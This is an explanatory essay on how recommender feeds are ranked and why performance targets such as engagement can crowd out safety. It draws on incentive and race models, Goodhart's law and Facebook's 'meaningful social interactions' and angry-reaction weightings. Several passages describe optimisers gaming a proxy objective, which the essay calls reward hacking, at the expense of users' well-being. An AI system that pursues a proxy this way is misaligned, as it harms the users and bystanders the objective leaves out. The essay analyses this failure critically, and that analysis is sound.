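# Performance targets and safety in deployed algorithms: recommender systems and safety-weighted objectives

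## How a feed is ranked and how its makers judge it

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for each user from a stock too large for anyone to look through, and puts them in order. Social media feeds are the best-known example, but search engines, streaming services and online shops work in similar ways. Companies judge these systems partly by performance metrics, which they try to raise, such as time spent in the app, clicks and daily users. They also use safety metrics, which track harm to users or other people, such as the share of all views that go to harmful posts. If time spent rises in the same month that more teenagers see posts encouraging self-harm, a company that tracks only time spent will count the month as a success.

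### From a stock of posts to a screen

Suppose a small account posts a video promoting a crash diet, and a user who doesn't follow that account later opens the app. Whether the video reaches her depends on a series of stages. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs these stages from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Platforms differ in the details, and neighbouring stages sometimes overlap, but the basic design seemed to be standard wherever public information existed.

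The first step is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules or flag them for special treatment later. The diet video comes close to breaking a rule against promoting eating disorders but doesn't break it, so it stays in the pool. Such material is usually called borderline content.

The system next has to cut millions or billions of items down to a few hundred candidates with little computation. Meta (2023) describes how this works for Explore, the part of Instagram where people discover new things. Several sources each fetch hundreds of posts. Some follow simple rules, such as taking whatever is popular nearby. Others use two neural networks, one that turns data about the user into a list of numbers and another that does the same for each post. Engineers train the networks so that the two lists are close together when the user is likely to engage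 with the post. Engagement here means what users visibly do with an item: click, watch, like, comment, share. A light model then ranks the thousands of candidates and passes only the best hundred to a heavier, more accurate model.

For each post that is left, the heavy model estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions. X (2026), in the notes to the published code of its For You feed, lists fifteen of them, from liking a post to reporting it. Meta puts the number of prediction models behind Facebook's Feed at over 100. A formula called the value model then combines the estimates into one score per post:

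score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The Σ means multiply each probability by its weight and add up the results. A weight sets how much one kind of action counts relative to others, and it is negative for actions that signal displeasure, such as tapping "see less". Here are the sums, using invented numbers, for the diet video and a cooking video that competes with it for the top of the screen.

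| Action | Weight | Diet video: probability | Diet video: contribution | Cooking video: probability | Cooking video: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Comment | 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Share | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Watch to the end | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Tap "see less" | −20 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 0.002 | −0.04 |
| Score | | | 1.28 | | 1.16 |

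The diet video ranks first. If the weight on a like rises from 1 to 3 and nothing else changes, the diet video scores 1.44 and the cooking video 1.56, so the cooking video ranks first instead. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that platforms adjust their weights often. No row in the table measures harm. "See less" comes closest, but it measures only displeasure, and a user with an eating disorder may well watch the diet video to the end, share it and never press that button.

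A final set of rules rearranges the scored list. Meta says that on Explore these rules can keep posts by the same author from appearing in a row, and can remove or lower items that other models have marked as potentially harmful. Lowering an item's score without removing it is called demotion. If a rule halves the score of any video that a classifier rates as probably harmful, the diet video drops to 0.64 and the cooking video takes its place. Thorburn and colleagues note that some platforms put such penalties inside the value model. The effect on the order is much the same.

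The system then shows the user the list and logs what she does. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe the resulting loop, in which the system determines what people see, people react to it, and their reactions become new training data, so that small distortions compound. Meta can retrain Explore's models every hour. If the user watches the diet video to the end, the models will probably rate similar videos higher for her by the evening. The log holds no reaction to the videos she never saw, and that gap is easy to mistake for lack of interest.

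### How a change gets launched

A slower loop runs through the company's staff. Shiffman, in *Feed Ranking and Social Harms*, draws it around the whole pipeline: the company has a few top-line metrics, its teams have goals derived from them, and experiments decide which changes to the ranking go live. (Shiffman is a fellow of the Integrity Institute, a community of people who have worked on such problems inside social media companies.)

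Suppose a team wants to raise time spent this quarter, and someone proposes raising the weight on watching to the end from 2 to 3. The team runs an A/B test, which gives the changed system to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change, and statistical tests determine how large that is. Time spent is half a per cent higher after two weeks, so the team launches the new weight for everybody, and it becomes the starting point for the next proposal. In the example above, the new weight increases the diet video's lead over the cooking video from 0.12 to 0.22, although nobody on the team was thinking about diet videos.

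Engineers can hand part of this search to software. In the method Meta describes, they choose the settings to tune, one metric to improve, and limits that certain other metrics must stay within. The software then tests combinations of settings on live users, sometimes for more than a month. Any metric that is neither the goal nor subject to a limit has no effect on the result.

Most company leaders aim for retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, and usually measure it by daily or monthly active users. According to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), TikTok aims for both retention and time spent. In a note on ranking by engagement that draws on experience in the field, Cunningham argues that leaders would give up a good deal of engagement for more daily users. Individual teams still often get targets for short-term engagement, mainly because it is easier to measure.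 A test can show within days that people click more, but it takes much longer to find out whether they will still be using the app next year.

So engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the company optimises in place of what it really wants. According to Cunningham, it is a reasonably good proxy for retention, since in experiments people with engagement-ranked feeds keep coming back more than people whose feeds show the newest posts first. But engagement and retention can move in opposite directions. When YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising watch time in 2012, clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term.

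Engagement is also used as a proxy for what is good for the user, which it tracks less closely. Moehring and colleagues observe that people comment both on posts they like and on posts they can't stand. A count of comments doesn't distinguish the two. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of X in which the ranking algorithm wrongly treated outrage as interest and filled people's feeds with posts that provoked it.

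### Three places where a target enters

A performance target can enter a feed through the training of the predictors, the weights, or the rule for launching changes. Judging an objective requires examining all three, because one can undo a precaution taken in another.

The training target is whatever engineers teach a model to predict. Thorburn and colleagues stress that the aim of this training is accuracy, so a model that predicts clicks is built to predict them correctly, not to produce them. Performance becomes a goal when engineers choose clicks as the thing to predict. A company can also train models to predict other things. Facebook asks some users whether a post was "worth your time" and predicts how others would answer, and it also predicts whether a post is problematic. If no model estimates harm, though, the value model can't give harm a negative weight.

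The weights set how much each prediction counts in the ranking, and they are the part that outsiders most often see. In some systems they are hard to separate from the training. Moehring and colleagues describe a design in which the platform first assigns a value to each kind of past behaviour and then trains a neural network to predict that value directly. The value placed on a like is then part of the training data, and there may be no short formula to publish. Weights also affect earlier stages of the process than the table above suggests. On Explore, engineers train the light model to guess which posts will top the heavy model's ranking. If a new weight changes that ranking, the light model will learn to pass along different posts, and a post that the new weights disfavour may never get a full score.

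The launch rule is the least visible of the three and can override the others. Suppose a safety team trains a good classifier for crash-diet videos and gives it a negative weight. In the A/B test, people see fewer such videos, and time spent falls by 0.2 per cent. If the company launches only changes that raise time spent, it won't use the classifier. If the change does launch, another team may later recover the 0.2 per cent with a seemingly harmless adjustment that brings the videos back. Shiffman writes that where staff are rewarded for engagement, anyone making a change for another purpose has to fight for it and then keep colleagues from reversing it by accident. Readers can't see any of this in a published formula, which is one reason to ask, as Moehring and colleagues do, that platforms disclose the metrics by which they judge their product teams as well as the weights.

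### Harms that need different numbers

"Harm" has so far meant a harmful post on a screen, for which there are established safety metrics. Shiffman lists prevalence, the percentage of all views that go to content that violates the rules, and concentration, the number of people who see one, two, three or more such items within a set period. If a million people view a hundred posts each and 50,000 of those views are harmful, prevalence is 0.05 per cent, whether 50,000 people each saw one harmful post or a thousand people each saw fifty. *Recommender Systems* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, emphasises this cumulative effect, since posts that would do little damage singly can do a lot in succession. It also raises a difficulty that counting posts can't resolve, which is that a video about someone's relapse into an eating disorder may help one viewer's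 recovery and set back another's.

Compulsive use is a separate problem because the harm, such as lost sleep, comes from the total amount of use, even if every item is harmless. Moehring and colleagues consider it well documented that long social media use cuts into adolescents' sleep. They call it plausible that engagement-ranked feeds in particular are to blame, but say more research is needed. Prevalence doesn't measure this harm at all, and a company that measures time spent counts an hour taken from someone's sleep as a gain.

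A recommender system can lead to unwanted contact when it suggests an adult's account to a child, the child accepts, and the adult starts sending messages. Both Moehring and colleagues and the eSafety Commissioner count such suggestions among the risks of recommender systems. A metric based on views of posts misses them because the suggestion itself contains nothing objectionable and the harm comes later, in the messages.

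A feed that spreads hatred of a minority can endanger members of that minority who have never used the app. Moehring and colleagues include incitement to violence among the harms that observers have linked to online platforms. They describe such systemic harms as widespread, caused by feedback between the recommender and other parties, and hard to reverse even after the company has improved the design. An ordinary A/B test is badly suited to finding these harms, because people outside the platform are in neither group and the test will show no difference if public life deteriorates equally for both groups.

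A company can therefore report a good figure for one kind of harm and know almost nothing about the rest. A safety metric is also only part of what is needed to call a feed acceptably safe. The tests, evidence and review that justify such a claim are its safety assurance, and they require people who define what counts as harmful, label samples by hand, keep the classifiers up to date and have the authority to stop a launch. Without that work, the metrics become unreliable. If a company moves half its labellers to another project, measured prevalence may go down simply because they find fewer harmful posts.

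Pursuing a performance metric such as time spent, clicks or daily users can therefore do damage in two ways. It can make the harm itself worse, and it can weaken the company's checks so much that the company can no longer detect the harm. The question is when each of these happens.

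## Why a performance target pushes safety aside

A performance target can crowd out safety through the algorithm, the way a company rewards its staff, and competition with other companies. Economists and computer scientists have modeled all three. The models are simple, but their conditions are explicit, so a reader can check whether a given company meets them.

### What the objective leaves out

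In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimising an incomplete objective does damage. In their model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all keep increasing forever. The designer gives an optimiser a proxy that covers only some of these attributes, and the optimiser improves the proxy for as long as it can. Nothing in the proxy prevents the optimiser from taking resources away from the attributes it leaves out.

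Their illustration is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' finite attention and limited screen space, so each further unit of an attribute uses up more of that limit than the last. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose the feed starts as a chronological list, with the invented values in the first row.

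| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises with each row of the table. Total value rises at first, then falls, and ends below where it began. The last step is the worst trade-off, since it removes the remaining two units of diversity and well-being to raise the proxy by 0.14.

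Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum, because the optimiser could trade anything above that minimum for a higher proxy. That outcome need not be bad overall, so a second theorem gives conditions that guarantee an overall loss. One is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this, because each extra unit of revenue is worth less, or takes more resources to produce, than the one before. The other condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains. If diversity and well-being could not drop below 3 in the example, the process would end at a total of 18.8, below the best point but above the start. When both conditions hold, the result applies to every choice of proxy attributes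 and every method of optimisation.

A feed fits much of this description. A slot that goes to one post can't go to another, and a teenager can lose a lot of sleep. But the theorem covers endless optimisation, and it doesn't establish when the gains turn into losses. A company that adjusts its weights for one quarter may still be between the first and second rows of the table.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares writing a complete objective to drafting a complete contract, which is usually impossible or too expensive. The parties to a contract also sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more when they renegotiate. Liu and Dean (2022), in *Engineering a Safer Recommender System*, explain why safety in particular tends to be left out. A self-driving car has a clear safety constraint, avoiding collisions, and its sensors can detect whether it is meeting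 that constraint. A system that recommends articles has an equally clear objective, getting a click, but a safety constraint such as not making the reader more depressed refers to a state of mind that the system doesn't observe and that researchers have no established way to estimate from behaviour.

Including harm in the objective is no guarantee either, if the weight on it is too low. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, model a feed that changes its users' opinions. The objective rewards recommendations that match what users already think, as a stand-in for engagement. It penalises polarised opinions, drift away from what users would think without the feed, and heavy exposure. In the simplest case, with the same weights for all users and topics, the problem is well behaved if

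polarisation penalty + drift penalty > (engagement weight)² / (4 × exposure penalty)

Because the engagement weight is squared, the penalties on the left may have to quadruple when it doubles. If the condition fails, opinions in the model can grow without bound, or there may be no best recommendation. Real opinions are bounded, so the formula is more useful as a warning about badly balanced objectives than as a forecast.

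Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work, under somewhat stronger assumptions about diminishing returns. The simplest is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in total value. But the company would have to hold many attributes constant, including some it has never listed.

Another remedy is to revise the proxy as conditions change. This fails if the optimiser can be wasteful, because it might destroy a lot of well-being for a little revenue. The only safe response would then be to switch it off at once. If the optimiser wastes nothing, the designer can build the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource, and update it before conditions change much. In the table, those attributes are revenue and engagement quality at the start. The designer should stop the optimiser once all four attributes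 reach 5, because an extra unit of each is then worth the same. Combining the two remedies works even better. If the designer always trades the most valuable attribute against the least valuable one and freezes the others, the process converges on the best state that the resources allow.

Revising the proxy in this way requires people who track the attributes it currently omits and can do so at least as fast as the system changes them. Whether a company has such people depends partly on what it rewards.

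### What staff are rewarded for

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills in the test. On this view, pay both motivates hard work and draws attention towards the tasks that are easy to measure.

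The same thing can happen to an engineer who divides her effort between performance work, t₁, and safety work, t₂. Suppose that her effort costs her

½(t₁² + t₂²) + k·t₁·t₂

If k is positive, the more she does of one task, the harder she finds it to do more of the other, since both draw on the same working week. Let a₁ be what a unit of performance effort brings her in bonuses, promotion prospects and satisfaction, and a₂ what a unit of safety effort brings her. She increases each kind of effort until the next unit costs her as much as it brings in. That gives two equations, a₁ = t₁ + k·t₂ and a₂ = t₂ + k·t₁, and solving them for safety effort gives

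t₂ = (a₂ − k·a₁) / (1 − k²)

or zero if that is negative. With k = 0.5 and a₁ = 1, a safety reward of 0.5 produces no safety work at all. A reward of 0.8 produces 0.4 units. If the company then raises the performance reward from 1 to 1.6 and leaves the safety reward at 0.8, safety work goes back to zero, even though nobody has cut the reward for it.

The company could respond by raising a₂ as well, if it could measure safety effort. Often it can't do that well, because the result of good safety work is harm that didn't happen. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when one task can't be measured at all, the only way to encourage it through pay is to reward the other task less. In the example, if performance effort is perfectly measurable, their formula puts the best performance reward at

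a₁ = B₁ − k·B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are what a unit of each kind of effort is worth to the company. This assumes that staff care enough about safety to do some of it unprompted. If both kinds of effort are worth 1, the company should pay 0.5 for performance instead of 1. If safety effort is worth 2, it should pay no performance bonus.

B₂ is the value of safety to the company, though, and users bear much of the harm. If the company loses little when users are harmed, for example by losing sleep, B₂ is low and strong performance bonuses are optimal under the formula. The model can explain how a company ends up with less safety work than its leaders want, but it doesn't show that the amount they want is enough.

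Holmstrom and Milgrom derive an even starker result for people who can shift their attention freely between tasks. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. They also suggest splitting the jobs, so that some employees do the easily measured tasks for strong rewards and others do the hard-to-measure ones. A separate safety team follows that logic only partly, because an engineer who changes a ranking weight affects both time spent and exposure to harm, and reorganising staff can't separate the two effects. Holmstrom and Milgrom accept a similar limit for the factory worker, who can always work faster by taking less care.

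Rules are another option, and in their analysis a company should rely on them most where performance is hard to measure. One example is a ban on launching ranking changes without a safety review. The ban removes a choice, so the company doesn't have to put a value on safety effort.

The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from sales forces and fast-food franchises. Electronics firms, for example, tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure, as the theory predicts. This evidence supports the general theory of incentives but doesn't test it on safety work. Shiffman's account of platform staff who have to fight for any change that doesn't raise engagement also fits the theory, but it is testimony and doesn't measure how much effort shifted away from safety.

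### When rivals cut corners

A company might get its internal incentives right and still cut back on safety for fear of losing to a less careful competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and it chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

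Take the case in which no team knows any capabilities, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than a rival's win. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that event it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ / (e·n)

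or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Every extra team beyond that point lowers the safety level. A larger μ raises it, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everybody's. For μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
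|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing how the teams compare is dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak will take risks, and so will a leader that sees a rival close behind. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the 60 per cent in the table to 20 per cent.

These patterns have exceptions. Teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, but when enmity (e) and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding rivals can also lower the risk when teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent.

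Recent experiments have tested similar games on human players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), anonymous pairs of participants each ran a company for at least five rounds and chose safe or unsafe development. Whoever made the most progress won, and players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the payoffs in a game like this. A safe step brings 1 unit of progress and costs money, while an unsafe step brings 1.5 units and adds to the risk of a setback. In any single round, the unsafe step has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, because the risk affects the player only at the end. A product team is in a similar position if its gains show up in a two-week test and the harm takes a year to appear. However, a game among strangers is weak evidence of how executives behave.

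*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or stop. It argues that a race isn't inevitable, because self-interest alone could favour stopping. A country that loses safely still receives 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so when W is small, a country gains little by winning. In the older model, enmity reduces the loser's payoff in the same way.

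Companies that compete for people's time, such as Meta and TikTok, differ somewhat from the teams in the model. They face less pressure because users can keep several apps, there is no single finishing line, and a company that falls behind one year can recover the next. But a social media company can harm some of its users and keep selling advertisements, while a team that causes a disaster in the model ends up with nothing. The role of μ applies more directly to these companies. Competition should threaten safety most where a small cut in safety wins many users, and least where the better product wins anyway.

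### What if performance and safety go together?

Performance and safety may often seem to align, because people dislike scams, spam and abuse and leave apps that are full of them. If safer items also perform better, a company that pursues performance will improve safety along the way.

The models allow for cases where pursuing a performance target helps. In the four-attribute example, total value rises with the proxy from 16 to 20 before it starts to fall. In the effort model, k can be negative, meaning that one kind of work makes the other easier. For instance, better software for recognising what a video contains could help with both ranking and detecting harm. With k = −0.5 and a₁ = 1, the engineer puts 0.67 units of effort into safety even if nobody rewards it. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the case for rewarding the measurable task is stronger when tasks are complementary in this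 way.

However, a positive correlation across all items is weaker support than it looks, because users see only the top of the ranking. Here are eight videos with invented scores for predicted engagement and for safety, where a higher safety score means less expected harm.

| Video | Engagement | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Scam advertisement | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated spam | 2 | 2 |
| Misleading clickbait | 3 | 4 |
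| Dull product review | 4 | 5 |
| Local news report | 5 | 7 |
| Cooking lesson | 6 | 8 |
| Celebrity quarrel | 7 | 6 |
| Crash diet | 8 | 3 |

Across the eight videos, the correlation between engagement and safety scores is 0.57, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. Among the three most engaging videos, it is −0.99. A feed of those three has an average safety score of 5.7, higher than the 4.5 expected from a random choice. A feed of only the top video scores 3, which is less safe than choosing at random. Most of the positive correlation comes from the scams and spam, which ranking by engagement removes. Among the remaining videos, those at the very top rank there largely because of things other than quality, such as anger or a fascination with thinness.

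This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the measure as the true goal plus an error and study how the measure correlates with the goal among the items with the highest measured values. The result depends on how often extreme errors occur. If errors follow a normal distribution, the correlation among these items fades, but extremely slowly. If errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that very large errors are less rare, the correlation can become negative.

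El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for errors with thick tails. If the overall correlation between the measure and the goal is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that reduces millions of posts to a few hundred candidates, and then to one screen, selects far less than 1 per cent of them.

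*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) makes the best formal case for the optimist. It shows that if the goal and the error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising for as long as the measure does, even if the error depends on the goal. This happens even though the correlation between the measure and the goal falls to zero among the top items. If the error is independent of the goal and has half its variance, each further unit on the measure eventually adds about two-thirds of a unit to the goal. But the paper also constructs a case in which very large errors are possible and occur with low values of the goal, so maximising the measure drives the goal to its minimum. Crash-diet videos would fit that pattern if whatever makes them so engaging also makes them harmful.

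A company can't tell from an overall correlation which of these cases it is in. It needs data on the extreme items. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback between a recommender and its users might produce them. In a simple simulation of one user whose preferences shift with the recommendations, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that pursuing the measure can work against the goal. They conclude that tests on a fixed set of past data are inadequate.

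The correlation may also change because the company acts on it. Liu and Dean consider it plausible that long comments on Facebook were only weakly linked to toxic posts until the company began to reward such comments in 2018, after which users and publishers adapted. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes this problem in its definition of reward hacking. The designer checks that a proxy correlates with the true goal under the current policy, which for a feed would be the present ranking. Reward hacking occurs if a system optimised for that proxy then does worse on the true goal than the current policy did. The single-video feed in the example meets this definition if the current policy is random choice.

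The proposed remedy is to penalise the new system for moving away from the old one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reports that this method guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in the true goal. The weaker the correlation between the proxy and the true goal, the closer the new system has to stay to the old one, which limits how much performance the company can gain.

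## Reading an objective and finding what it leaves out

Only the company has full data on its most engaging posts, and collecting it takes time. The objective is quicker to check, and a careful reader can often use it to predict what will go wrong.

A reader can find what an objective leaves out by drawing up a table with one row for every action that raises or lowers a post's score. The columns list the action, its weight, who can produce it without the effort or goodwill the designers had in mind, and which harms also produce it. The reader then goes through a separate list of harms and marks each one that wouldn't show up in any row. That list can reasonably start with the harms described earlier, which are harmful posts, compulsive use, unwanted contact, and damage to people who don't use the app.

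Doubling every weight leaves the order of the posts unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter, and each can conveniently be stated as a number of likes. A large weight on a rare action can add less to a score than a small weight on a common one, so multiplying each weight by the typical probability of its action helps show which rows matter most.

The third column should cover authors as well as viewers. A viewer has to write a comment herself, but an author can get hundreds of comments by posting something that people will argue about.

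### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour posts that led friends and family to interact. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

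Facebook turned "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, into a points system. The point values below come from Hagey and Horwitz and from CNN Business, which reported on an internal note about the metric. The last two columns give judgements a reader could have made in January 2018.

| Action | Points | Who can produce it cheaply | Harm that produces it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | Anyone, with one tap | Harmful posts that people enjoy |
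| Reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 | Anyone, with a slightly longer press | Posts written to enrage |
| Reshare without added text | 5 | Anyone who doesn't stop to read the post | False stories and rumours |
| Significant comment | 30 | Any author who can start a quarrel | Insults and harassment |
| Significant message or reshare | 30 | Any author with an alarming story | False stories, scams, unwanted messages |

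(The two accounts differ on event RSVPs, which get 30 points in one and 15 in the other.)

The row for comments is the weakest. According to CNN Business, a comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. "You are a complete idiot" would qualify and score as much as thirty likes. Facebook could multiply the total by 0.5 for interactions between members of the same group and by 0.3 for those between strangers. But if two strangers traded ten such insults under a post, they would still add 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points, as much as ninety full-value likes on a holiday photo.

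None of the reported point values is negative, so a user who feels worse after reading a post cannot lower its total, and pressing the angry face raises it.

By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and the decline in comments slowed. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Staff also found that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

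The harms in the fourth column soon appeared. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook about a post on things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 per cent and attributed the change to the new algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Facebook's data scientists found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

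This evidence has gaps. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook traffic and had just lost some of it, the party's figures are its own estimate, and a high share of misinformation among reshares doesn't prove that the new points caused it. Still, the parties were admitting to conduct that reflected badly on them, and people in several countries described the same mechanism. An ordinary A/B test would probably not have detected it, because users in both groups see whatever the parties post.

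### The term that staff wanted to remove

Facebook's data scientists eventually traced much of the problem to one part of the formula, which they called downstream MSI. When the algorithm scored a post for a user, it counted the comments and reshares it predicted from her and from people further down the chain of reshares.

Suppose a family photo would earn 3 points from this user and 0.5 from people further down the chain, while a rumour would earn 1 point from her and 6 from the others. The rumour ranks higher, by 7 to 3.5, but the photo would rank higher, by 3 to 1, without the downstream term. The term leads the system to show the user a post she is less interested in, because she might pass it on.

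In early tests, reducing the term for posts about civic matters and health helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Limiting the change to certain topics requires a classifier that recognises them. An undated internal Facebook post proposes extending the change to all content in "at-risk" countries, because the classifier for civic posts had low coverage in many of them. The team planned to judge the result by its effects on inflammatory content and misinformation, as well as on MSI and the number of sessions. A colleague asked whether the evidence linking long reshare chains to misinformation came only from the United States.

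Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented a broader version to Zuckerberg in April 2020. She said he was open to testing it but didn't think the company could "go broad", and she told colleagues: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That launch rule is close to circular. Facebook had tuned the feed to produce as much MSI as possible, partly by including a term for downstream MSI. If engineers had tuned it well, removing that term would almost certainly reduce MSI. A company that judges corrections to its objective by the objective's own metric will reject most of them, regardless of their effect on users. Facebook needed to judge the change by a different measure, such as the survey ratings that had fallen in 2018 or the prevalence of misinformation.

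Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. This fairly answers anyone who blames the algorithm for polarisation as a whole, but the claim in the memos was only that the formula rewarded divisive posts and that publishers had noticed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to accepting that claim. He said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had an integrity team to track down and reduce such problems. The integrity team had found this problem, but Zuckerberg declined to apply its proposal widely.

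In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive topics such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits.

### Five points for an angry face

The weight given to reactions caused a separate argument. Facebook had added five reactions to the like button ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry"), and from 2017 each counted as much as five likes. Staff objected early, and The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes one who warned that the weighting could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones and let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

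The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that a proposal to lower the weight of reactions failed at the last moment in 2019, and that Facebook cut the weight to one and a half likes in 2020. Facebook later set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. According to Nieman Lab (2021), users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active on Facebook as before.

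The Cato Institute objected to how the press told this story. All the new reactions had the same weight, and people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" affected post rankings far more. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* makes a similar complaint and proposes a duller headline saying that Facebook overweighted all its new emojis, with unintended consequences.

Both are right about the intention, and Cato is right about the totals. But totals across the whole platform don't determine which of two posts ranks higher. A post with 100 likes and 60 angry faces gets 100 + 60 × 5 = 400 points, while one with 300 likes and no reactions gets 300, regardless of how many hearts other posts receive. If the angry reaction's weight is zero, the order reverses. For safety, it matters which posts collect the angry faces, and *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports internal research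 that linked them to misinformation and toxicity. The results of setting the weight to zero support that link.

The designers' mistake is easier to see in the table than in the headline, because one row covered both delight and fury. The reader should split any action that can express opposite feelings into two rows and ask whether each deserves the weight. Facebook's staff considered doing this in 2019, but one of them wrote that they had chosen caution by "not trying to distinguish different reaction types".

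*How Facebook Fills the Feed* also reports that an average post scored a few hundred points, but some scored a billion or more, with no cap. A demotion that halved the score of a post with a million points would leave it with 500,000, still far ahead of ordinary posts. To know whether a penalty has any effect, a reader needs the range of scores as well as the size of the penalty.

### Engagement rises towards the rule line

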